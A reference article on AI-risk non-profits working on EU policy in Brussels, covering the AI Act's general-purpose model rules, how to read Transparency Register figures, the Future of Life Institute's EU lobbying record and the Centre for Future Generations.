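# AI-risk think tanks and NGO offices in Brussels

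## Why AI-risk groups came to Brussels, and how their size is recorded

Several non-profits that work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control, have offices or policy teams focused on European Union institutions. They include the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit; the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and its 2026 spin-out Arq; The Future Society, which works on AI governance; and SaferAI, which follows EU policy from Paris. Pour Demain (Swiss), GovAI (British), CeSIA (French) and Talos, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI policy, have smaller teams. Together, these groups are a tiny part of Brussels lobbying. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, found 17,269 organisations on the EU's lobbying register in April 2026, 27% of them NGOs.

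AI-risk groups took an interest in Brussels mostly because of the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021. The Commission's *AI Act* overview describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applicants, and left most of the rest alone. A model that can write, program and answer questions about chemistry has no single use, so it fitted this scheme badly. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The two institutions reached a deal in December 2023.

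The added rules gave AI-risk groups a reason to open offices in Brussels. They bind any company that puts a model on the EU market, including American companies, so a team of two or three people in Brussels could hope to affect laboratories in San Francisco. The rules also cover dangers that concern these groups. For the most capable models, these include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The articles are short and leave a good deal of the detail to documents that officials and outside experts write afterwards. A handful of specialists can probably influence those documents more than they could a vote of the whole Parliament.

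This is an inference from timing and subject matter. It fits the earliest groups less well, since the first teams started around 2020, before there was a draft to amend. But it was already clear by then that legislation was coming, because the Commission had published a White Paper on AI in February 2020.

### What the Act requires, and who enforces it

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these duties alongside the heavier ones for models with "systemic risk".

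Systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread through everything that firms build on them. The full definition, in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (an unofficial copy of the law), covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Catastrophic risk is only one part of this, and the same chapter is just as relevant to groups with quite different concerns.

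The main test for such models, set by Article 51(2), is whether training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold may still argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the criteria by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the Act itself. Groups that want the rules to cover more or fewer models can therefore keep lobbying the Commission long after the vote on the Act.

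A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission and report incidents. It must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024).

The AI Office supervises all this. The definition in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* makes it a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and any mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. An NGO that lobbies the AI Office is therefore lobbying the Commission, under the Commission's rules on meetings. The office is also thinly staffed for its task. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported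 a new enforcement team of 38 people.

The Code of Practice spells out how companies can meet the Act's terse legal duties in their daily work. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Its chapters on transparency and copyright address all providers. AI-risk groups care about the third, the Safety and Security chapter, which addresses only the few providers with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance some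 other way. This gives the Code a force close to law for signatories, although no parliament voted on it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2020 | The first AI-risk teams start work on EU policy |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal that covers general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 30 September 2024 | Drafting of the Code of Practice begins |
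| July 2025 | The Commission receives the final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on general-purpose models start to apply |
| 2026 | Arq splits off from the Centre for Future Generations |
| 19 June 2026 | The Act's Advisory Forum meets for the first time |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models |

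AI model providers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. For models already on the market in August 2025, it must wait another year.

The AI Office used the new powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions concerned safety, security and external evaluation of models, and a second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training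 data. The groups' requests have also shifted from drafting to enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to use the powers in full, up to fines and removal from the market.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which matter most to many digital-rights groups, by more than a year. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that AI-risk groups work on. It also added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse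 material, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

### The ways in

The easiest channel is the public consultation, where anybody can comment on a Commission draft. In November 2026, for instance, the Commission was taking comments on a template that certain users of high-risk systems will have to fill in to assess those systems' effect on fundamental rights.

Commissioners and their private offices may meet only organisations on the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of those who try to influence its institutions. Organisations must also register to get a long-term pass to the Parliament or to speak at its committee hearings. Kergueno writes that rules of December 2024 extended the ban on meeting unregistered organisations to more than 1,400 Commission officials. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) may still meet anyone, but they must publish the meetings.

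Interested groups could contribute to the Code of Practice through a separate process while the experts were drafting it. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes an online opening session attended by nearly 1,000 people, who then divided into four working groups. A closing message to participants, reproduced by the picture-industry association CEPIC, listed more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses across three drafts. With so many participants, almost any interested group can truthfully say it took part, but a claim to have changed the text needs much better evidence.

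Standards committees are slower but may matter more in the long run. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice only until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU accepts as a route to compliance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards in committees whose experts usually come through national standards institutes. An NGO that wants to influence them needs someone with the technical background who can commit several years to the work.

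Finally there is the Advisory Forum, a standing body of companies, academics and civil society that advises the Commission and the AI Board, the committee of national governments. The call for members closed in September 2025, but seven months later the Commission had still not announced a selection. On 29 April 2026 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published a protest letter, *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, signed by thirty organisations and five researchers, including Amnesty International, Access Now and European Digital Rights. None of the AI-risk groups appears on the list of signatories in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, but that may mean only that ECNL collected signatures in its own circle.

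The signatories' complaint partly explains the purpose of a Brussels office. Without the Forum, they wrote, many discussions about implementation were mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, and contributing to them often required established networks, institutional knowledge and proximity to Brussels. A group that can pay for a permanent team has all three or can acquire them.

The European Commission announced the members of the AI Act Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), together with a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications, and they first met on 19 June. On 16 November they adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests, according to the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second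 meeting*. The non-commercial co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, is from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the April letter.

The delay still left the institutions without a Forum to consult in the first half of 2026, while they were settling the Omnibus, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). It also counts only 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members, about a fifth. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have seats too.

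### Four kinds of presence

"In Brussels" can mean several things. The Centre for Future Generations has its headquarters in the city. The Future of Life Institute has its head office in the United States and a branch office in Brussels for EU work. Some groups employ an EU policy team but declare no Brussels address, so it is unclear where the team works. SaferAI is based in another capital and works on EU files from there.

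Entries in the Transparency Register partly help to tell these apart. Each gives the address of the head office and of any office in charge of EU relations, but organisations have some freedom in what they list as their head office. Kergueno notes that the register lists Google as Irish and the Chinese carmaker BYD as Dutch, because each entered the location of a subsidiary.

Arrival dates need similar care, because the date of a group's first entry in the register may not be when it opened an office in Brussels. New registrations ran to several hundred a year for most of the past decade, but there were 4,112 in 2025. Kergueno attributes the increase largely to new rules that made registration a condition for certain contacts. A group that first registered in 2025 may therefore have worked in the city for years. Other groups register before they start lobbying, since the register accepts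 organisations that are still preparing to do so. The first entry date is still useful for checking what a group says about its own history.

### How to read the Transparency Register

Organisations supply nearly all the information in their EU Transparency Register entries, and the register's *Guidelines* make them responsible for its accuracy. A secretariat screens applications, can ask questions and can remove an organisation that breaks the code of conduct, but it does not audit accounts. Organisations must update their entries every year, so a quoted figure can be many months old.

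The staff figure causes the most misunderstanding. An organisation does not declare all its employees. It declares the people who try to influence EU policy on its behalf, interns and volunteers included, and the share of working time that each spends on it. The register then converts these shares into full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one full post. Take a group with three people at 75% of their time, one at 50% and two at 25%:

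3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 3.25 FTE

The full-time equivalent (FTE) figure measures effort aimed at the EU institutions and doesn't show how large the organisation is. The six people here are recorded as 3.25 FTE. Thirteen people at 25% each would produce the same figure, and so would the same six if their organisation had sixty other employees who did no work on EU policy.

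Think tanks' staff time is also hard to estimate. The register covers research meant to influence EU policy, but not work that only follows policy for academic purposes. Someone who writes a paper on model evaluations and then sends it to the AI Office could defensibly declare a quarter of their time or nearly all of it. The rules call for a good-faith estimate, and two similar groups can honestly reach different ones, so a gap of one or two FTE between small teams means little.

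Money is even harder to compare, because companies and trade associations declare an estimate of what they spend on EU lobbying, while bodies that represent no commercial interests declare their total annual budget. So an NGO's declared millions are not comparable with a technology firm's lobbying costs. These separate requirements date from September 2021. LobbyFacts, a database that two lobbying watchdogs run on the register's data, criticises them for inviting confusion, and Transparency International's database, Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, warns that side-by-side comparisons between the categories are "now factually misleading".

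The same rule distorts comparisons among the NGOs. An organisation with branches in several countries registers once for all of them, so the budget on its entry should cover every branch. An international foundation with two people in Brussels can therefore look far richer than a think tank whose entire staff works there, even if the think tank spends more on the EU. A new organisation that has not closed a financial year can postpone its figures for up to 24 months, so its entry may show no budget.

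In the register, a non-commercial body must name only those contributors who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its total budget. A donor could therefore give €900,000 to a group with a budget of €10 million and stay unnamed. This matters for groups whose links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, have become a point of dispute, because the register will show a dominant funder but can miss many smaller ones with similar views.

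Under the register's rules, an expert who answers an EU institution's specific request for information is not lobbying, and neither is a contractor who makes submissions under a contract with the Commission. Groups must declare EU grants in their register entries, but not income from public procurement. A group that does paid work for the AI Office could therefore have closer ties to it than its register entry shows.

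Meeting counts, which journalists like because they look objective, now cover more officials than they used to. Until the end of 2024, the LobbyFacts totals covered meetings with Commissioners, members of their private offices and directors-general, who head departments. Since 1 January 2025, they have also covered lower-ranking officials with management functions. The change has greatly increased the totals. Kergueno counted 27,523 Commission meetings between December 2024 and late April 2026, more than in the whole of the previous five-year term.

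A group with two listed meetings in 2024 and twelve in 2025 may have been seeing the same people in both years, because the rules on which meetings are listed changed in between. The change matters especially for AI policy, because the AI Office sits inside a larger department and its managers rank below the director-general. A meeting with one of them in 2024 would normally not have been listed. Counts from before and after the change can each be used to rank organisations within their own period, but a trend across both periods mostly reflects the change in the rules.

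Parliament's records have a different flaw, which is that MEPs log meetings under inconsistent names. Only slightly more than half of MEPs consistently use an organisation's name as it appears in the register. Transparency International's own EU office is listed under at least three names. A search for a small group that has an abbreviation or recently changed its name can easily miss some of its meetings.

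## The Future of Life Institute's EU office

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 by MIT professor Max Tegmark, works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. In Brussels it is known mainly for arguing, from 2021 onwards, that the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI, which the Commission's draft had left out. The final law does cover it, and FLI counts this as partly its own work. The record supports a fairly modest version of that claim. FLI was early and well prepared, but many others pushed for the same change, and the Act doesn't include the independent checks before release that FLI repeatedly requested.

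### People and money

Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined FLI in May 2021, a month after the Commission published its draft. The Brussels office opened around the middle of that year, according to NEWS.am, an Armenian news site that summarised a 2022 Politico article about FLI. FLI's entry in the Transparency Register (number 787064543128-10) dates from 24 June 2021, so in this case the registration date roughly matches the office's opening.

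In January 2022 the EU team was still only Brakel and Risto Uuk, an Estonian policy researcher who had worked for the World Economic Forum. That month they wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that they were looking for a third person. They named the "(existential) risk" of increasingly powerful AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons as their two priorities in Europe. They had also been in touch with several national governments, including those of France, Sweden and Estonia. These contacts mattered because the Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and the country holding it drafts the compromise texts.

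Politico counted three staff in late 2022. By May 2025, the register entry listed an address on Avenue des Arts in Brussels and six people, equal to 3.25 full-time staff. If the first two staff worked full time on EU policy, staff time had grown by more than half in three years, while headcount had tripled. Risto Uuk now leads the work as Head of European Policy and Research, according to his Future of Life Institute staff page.

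FLI's endowment came from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Politico also named Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its backers. The most precise public figures on FLI's recent income come from the German parliament's lobbying register. FLI's entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists about €38.5 million in gifts for 2025. The Lightcone Foundation gave at least €38.46 million of this as an unrestricted donation. Because FLI declared the sums in bands of €10,000, the total from all other donors can only be placed between €20,000 and €40,000. FLI reported no public grants above €10,000. The entry does not list the Lightcone Foundation's own funders.

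FLI does not publish how much it spends on EU work. The budget in its EU register entry covers the whole organisation, including its American campaigns and its grants, one of them to The Future Society. The staff figure can be used to estimate the EU office's cost roughly. If a full-time post in Brussels costs €100,000 a year with overheads (an assumption, and perhaps a low one), then 3.25 posts cost €325,000, which is under 1% of the gifts FLI received in 2025. Even at three times that cost, the office would be a small expense for FLI. Its cost could also exceed the entire budget of some groups it works alongside.

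### From the first draft to an exemption

Before the draft AI Act came out in April 2021, FLI had already commented on the Commission's White Paper and published an open letter from European AI researchers, according to its page *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. With the draft, FLI had a specific problem to work on.

The draft Act classified each system by its "intended purpose", the use for which its maker supplies it. FLI often illustrated the difficulty with two image-recognition programs, one that spots signs of skin cancer and one that spots potholes. Each has an obvious intended purpose. A program that does both has two, and a large language model has countless purposes, including some that nobody planned. The maker of such a model could therefore escape the Act's duties, while a small firm that built a recruitment tool on it would have to meet all of them without being able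 to inspect the model's workings.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent the Commission its comments on the draft AI Act in August 2021, in *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). The paper did not yet have a separate heading for general-purpose AI. According to the summary in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021), FLI mainly asked for a ban on all AI manipulation that damages fundamental rights or seriously distorts people's decisions, and a duty on providers to consider effects on society. It also wanted providers to assess the risks of a whole system, whereas the draft classified a system by a single use. FLI gave the example of an AI that assesses students, which the draft would regulate for that use but not when it made biased recommendations in educational materials.

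FLI made a much bolder request in the 2021 paper, that the European AI Board be able to change the Act "on its own and without restrictions", according to AI Digital Ethics Utrecht's reading notes, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*. The student who wrote the notes thought this would give one body too much power. The legislators evidently agreed, since the final Act lets the Commission amend only certain parts, such as the criteria for systemic risk.

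The Council's first response went against FLI. The Commission's draft had left a gap on general-purpose systems, and in November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, proposed an explicit exemption. Under its new Article 52a, these systems would fall outside the Act unless someone used them in combination with a high-risk application. The extract in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) gives the reasoning that such systems should not count as having an intended purpose. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, an academic commentary, also read the text as excluding all general-purpose AI.

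### FLI's proposal of March 2022 and the French text

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) put general-purpose systems first and offered draft legal text for a definition and three new articles, numbered 4a to 4c.

Under Article 4a, the original provider would have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". It would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to firms further down the supply chain, check regularly for new risks, and register the system in an EU database.

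Under Article 4b, a notified body would examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation before the system went on sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU countries authorise to check products such as medical devices. This was the most demanding part of the proposal, because the Commission's draft required only the provider's own assessment for most high-risk systems.

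Under Article 4c, the developer would be responsible as the provider by default, and a company that adapted the system for a high-risk use would also become a provider.

FLI gave mostly economic and practical reasons. It argued that a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it, and cited research that had found anti-Muslim bias in one general-purpose system. It said the developers, "almost exclusively large multinational companies headquartered in the US or China", were best placed to test their own models, and that one assessment at the source would spare hundreds of European companies from each doing the same work. FLI hardly mentioned catastrophic risk in this argument, although it did point out that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to do calculations as it grew, and that larger systems would probably acquire riskier abilities.

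On 21 March 2022 Tegmark spoke by video link at a hearing in the European Parliament, FLI's first appearance there. His main request was the one about Article 15. Jones (2022) reported in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* that several other speakers also wanted the exemption removed. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, compared general-purpose AI to chemicals, whose makers have responsibilities even if they don't know what each buyer will do with them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said many AI researchers found the exemption puzzling. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs in charge of the Act, wanted "as few exclusions as possible". Jones also counted Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights as agreeing, but the remarks he quoted were about the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, not about the exemption.

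France, which had taken over the chair, deleted the Slovenian exemption in May 2022. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French text added Articles 4a to 4c and applied some of the Act's requirements to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". These included a risk management system and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

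*FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) ran the headline "France backs major FLI position". Shortly before, FLI had held a workshop on general-purpose AI for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards, a law professor then working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Uuk had also written an article with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), which was published on 31 May, after the French text.

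FLI's text does resemble the French one, but some of the similarities are weak evidence that the French text drew on FLI's. Both used the numbers 4a to 4c, but *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), FLI's own paper, says that France was thinking of moving the Slovenian article to 4a and that committees in the Parliament had tabled amendments to it, so the number was already in circulation. The shared wording of the definitions is even weaker evidence, because FLI took the phrase "generally applicable functions such as image/speech recognition" and the list of examples that follows it from the Council's Slovenian text. Anyone who compared only the French text and FLI's paper could easily conclude, wrongly, that the Council had copied this wording from FLI.

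### Retreat, ChatGPT and the final deal

The companies then pushed back. In September 2022 the software trade association BSA published an industry letter against a new text from the Czech presidency. According to the letter, the text would require all general-purpose AI to meet most of the Act's requirements before sale, regardless of risk or use. The companies objected on principle, arguing that the Act was supposed to regulate risky uses and that a tool without a fixed use did not belong in it.

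The Council's final position, in December 2022, was a compromise that gave FLI much less than the French draft had seemed to promise. The Commission would later adopt an implementing act (a kind of secondary legislation) specifying how the high-risk rules applied to general-purpose systems, after a detailed impact assessment, instead of the rules applying directly. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) called this a contextual approach. FLI's main objections were that the implementing act would delay the rules, that providers could assess themselves, and that a provider could escape its duties by stating in the instructions that nobody may put the system to a high-risk use.

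ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI widely familiar by June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act. The position included direct duties for providers of "foundation models", meaning large models that other developers build on, and proposed an AI Office.

The following month, FLI set out its demands for the last round of negotiations in *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023). Brakel and Uuk preferred the Parliament's direct duties but the Council's broader category. They feared that separate rules for foundation models would reward companies with lighter duties for refusing to let European firms build on their models. Anthropic then offered its model Claude only as a finished product, they wrote, so Claude would not have counted as a foundation model, while OpenAI's GPT-4 would.

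Brakel and Uuk repeated the demand for a notified body and added "know-your-customer" checks, which they borrowed from banking. A provider would ask its business customers what they planned to do with a model, check from time to time whether they were doing it, and restrict or withdraw access if the use became dangerous. They pointed out that Microsoft had already proposed a version of such checks and that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged the need for independent audits. They also wanted an independent EU agency to which developers would have to disclose release plans for systems still under development.

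The negotiators agreed on new rules for general-purpose models, separate from the rules for high-risk systems. The presidency of the Council of the EU explained in a note that these rules needed more centralised enforcement, which the AI Office would provide. The table compares the final Act with FLI's requests.

| What FLI asked for | In the final Act? |
|---|---|
| Coverage of general-purpose AI by default (2022) | Yes, through separate rules for models |
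| Duties on the original developer (2022) | Yes |
| High-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible" (2022) | No; all models have lighter duties, and those with systemic risk have some heavier ones |
| Assessment of foreseeable misuse by every provider (2022) | In part, within the risk assessment for models with systemic risk |
| Registration of every system in an EU database (2022) | In part; providers must notify the Commission of models above the computing threshold |
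| Examination by a notified body before release (2022, 2023) | No |
| Know-your-customer checks (2023) | No |
| No exemption for providers who rule out high-risk uses (2023) | Yes; the duties on models do not depend on the use |
| An independent EU agency (2023) | In part; there is an AI Office, but it belongs to the Commission |

FLI got most of what it wanted on who and what the Act covers, but little of what it wanted on how strict the Act is. Its other requests had mixed results. The ban on manipulation now extends beyond subliminal techniques to deceptive and purposefully manipulative ones, and people who report breaches of the Act have EU whistleblower protection. FLI also wanted the ban to cover manipulation that harms society at large, but the final article protects only persons and groups of persons.

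### How much credit FLI deserves

On its staff page for Uuk, FLI says he "contributed to shaping" the rules on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. The claim is carefully worded and very likely true, but it would also be true of many other people.

Before FLI's March 2022 paper, ALLAI had argued that an exemption would push the whole burden onto downstream firms. This was the central economic argument, and FLI credited ALLAI for it. Axel Voss, a German MEP, had also already put a version of FLI's definition and default coverage into his first draft opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee, again by FLI's own account, though he may have heard the idea from FLI in 2021. Groups with no particular interest in catastrophic risk wanted the same coverage. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act* presented a brief by researchers from AI Now, the Distributed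 AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere, with more than 50 further signatories. Among them was Timnit Gebru, known for her work on bias in AI. In *How the EU can take on general purpose AI*, the Mozilla Foundation separately asked for a fair division of duties between developers and the firms that adapt their models, with special treatment for open source.

The timing is the best argument that FLI had influence. France reversed the exemption half a year before ChatGPT came out, when few politicians had a reason to think about language models, so public alarm can't explain the change. Somebody must have persuaded officials that the exemption was a mistake, and FLI was among the few organisations with staff in Brussels, finished legal text and contacts with the French government. It plausibly had some influence on the French text. The case for its influence on the final Act is weaker,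 because the Council had retreated from the French position by December 2022 and the Parliament took up the subject again in a completely different political climate. Testimony from the French officials who rewrote the article would be better evidence than further comparison of texts.

### Politico's portrait and the charge of distraction

Politico's article appeared in late 2022, shortly after Musk bought Twitter. According to NEWS.am's summary, it described FLI as an influential lobby that, despite its links to Silicon Valley, had beaten Google and Microsoft on some of the most controversial parts of the Act. Most people agreed that FLI had been effective. Kai Zenner, who advised Voss on digital policy, called its staff pragmatic and praised their legal and technical expertise, but thought they were "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

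Zenner's view deserves some weight because he worked on the Act every day and did not work for FLI. The claim about Google and Microsoft looks weaker in hindsight, because a few weeks later the Council left the details to a future implementing act, which was much closer to what the industry wanted.

According to the article, FLI's position had two weaknesses. MEPs might not want to meet a group that Musk had funded, since his mass layoffs at Twitter had drawn regulators' attention. FLI also had ties to effective altruism, and some people worried that a lobby with such backers would draw attention to unlikely future threats and away from harms that AI was already causing.

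Brakel answered in the same article that the two belong together. He mentioned plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on algorithms that maximise engagement. "These are AI safety failures today," he said, and more powerful systems could make the harm worse.

FLI's papers from these years partly support him. They discuss bias, manipulation, whistleblowers and citizens' right to complain at length, and FLI made some of these requests together with consumer and digital-rights groups such as BEUC and AlgorithmWatch. FLI may have adjusted its arguments to its audience, since its papers for Brussels were about small businesses and discrimination, while the job advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum put existential risk first. But it hardly hid the connection between these concerns. In its public newsletter of May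 2022, FLI argued that regulating general-purpose AI would reduce current risks such as gender and racial bias, and would also create a culture of safety before the systems became more powerful.

It is harder to say whether FLI took up time that MEPs would otherwise have spent on present harms. The Act did include the fundamental-rights assessment that digital-rights groups had requested, at least for certain users of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments later delayed the rules on high-risk systems but not those on general-purpose models, which is the kind of outcome the critics feared. However, FLI's own requests did not include that delay, and in 2022 and 2023 it was asking for stricter rules on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

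### A reference site run by a lobby

FLI's most widely used product in Europe is probably its website about the AI Act, online since at least January 2022. The site contains the text of the law, analyses and news, an AI Act Explorer for browsing the law's articles, and a Compliance Checker that helps companies work out their duties. Uuk also writes the EU AI Act Newsletter, published every two weeks. According to *Risto Uuk*, an author profile at Tech Policy Press, the newsletter has over 45,000 subscribers and the website is one of the top search results for the AI Act. FLI more recently reported over 50,000 subscribers for it. FLI's general newsletter, which covers its work worldwide, has more than 70,000.

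FLI says the website is meant to provide up-to-date information and help people implement the Act. FLI fought for the law and has good reason to want this, because companies complain less about rules they can understand, and a small firm that learns in ten minutes that it has hardly any duties is less likely to join a campaign against the Act.

FLI probably gets other benefits from Uuk's newsletter that it doesn't advertise. A newsletter gives its author a reason to talk to everybody who works on the subject, and regular readers are more likely to answer his emails. It also gives him some influence over what they hear about. When The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter asking EU leaders to use their enforcement powers in full, Uuk's newsletter reported it to tens of thousands of subscribers. The letter was relevant and reporting it was ordinary journalism, but an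 editor who wants strict enforcement will choose his items a little differently from one who wants less regulation, even if every item is accurate.

The service has to be reliable for this to work. Readers have some protection because a compliance tool that exaggerated companies' duties, or a newsletter that read like a campaign leaflet, would soon lose the lawyers and officials who make the service valuable. Readers also need to know who runs the site, which they can't tell from a web address made up of the law's name and the EU's domain ending. FLI lists the site openly on its own pages and in its German register entry. The number of newsletter subscribers doesn't show whether any of them changed their mind about a clause in the Act.

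### After the vote

FLI's aims became narrower once the Act was final. In June 2024, it told the German register that it wanted the AI Act to regulate general-purpose models (Bundestag, *EU-KI-Gesetz*, 2024). A year later, it had replaced this goal with a demand that the Code of Practice, which the drafters were then finishing, require testing by qualified and independent third parties (Bundestag, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes*, 2025).

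The 2025 proposal was a reduced version of the notified body from 2022. Under the Act itself, a notified body would have examined a provider's paperwork and quality management, and the provider could not have sold its model without passing. Under the 2025 proposal, outside experts would test the model, but only companies that signed a voluntary code would have to give them access. The reason for both was that a company that profits from a release should not be the only judge of its safety. The subject was still open in August 2026, when the AI Office's first formal questions to providers covered external evaluation.

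Uuk is also writing a doctorate at KU Leuven on how to assess and reduce the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. With co-authors, he has produced a taxonomy of these risks and a survey of experts on possible countermeasures. The topic is useful to both FLI and the AI Office. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, and officials deciding what a provider must test for need a more detailed list. This work may well influence enforcement more than another position paper would, but it also means that a lobbyist is helping to define the categories regulators use. FLI does not conceal this, as his job title covers both policy and research.

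By 2026 EU legislation had become less prominent in FLI's publications. The newest document on its AI Act page is a November 2024 comment on the Scientific Panel. The only specific proposal left in its German register entry of June 2026 is a treaty on autonomous weapons that would ban those operating outside meaningful human control. FLI described its contacts with German politicians as mainly about military AI and strengthening the state's ability to deal with advanced AI. The summaries of its seven general newsletters from May to November 2026 mention the EU once, when enforcement of the AI Act began. They mostly cover American politics, the AI companies and international agreements.

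FLI has not necessarily left the field. In its Berlin entry, which covers lobbying of German institutions, FLI named Brakel, Tegmark and their colleague Anna Hehir as its lobbyists but declared no money or staff time for 2025. The Brussels team may be doing more of its work in meetings, in research and through Uuk's newsletter, none of which produces a position paper.

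## The Centre for Future Generations and its spin-out, Arq

The Centre for Future Generations is a think tank headquartered in Brussels, with Dutch founders, that works on four technologies, including AI. While FLI concentrated on the text of the AI Act, the centre's AI team wanted the EU to build a large public AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. The President of the Commission had raised this idea before the centre published its first report on it, so the dates don't support the centre's claim that it helped put the idea on the EU's agenda. The centre did then produce a detailed design. In 2026 it moved its AI work into a new organisation, Arq, whose best-known project so far is much more pessimistic about Europe's chances of building leading AI models.

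### From Rotterdam to Brussels

Steven Schuurman, a technology entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot, a social entrepreneur, launched the organisation in March 2021 as the International Center for Future Generations. It hired its first staff and opened an office in Rotterdam a year later. It set up a Belgian non-profit association in May 2023 and its Brussels headquarters that September, according to *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (International Center for Future Generations, 2023). By then FLI had been in the city for two years, and the political deal on the AI Act was three months away. The centre arrived too late to have much influence on the law's main text, which may be one reason it looked for a project of its own.

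The centre still used its original name in September 2024 but had dropped "International" from it by the time of its 2025 publications, so searches of MEPs' meeting records need to cover both names.

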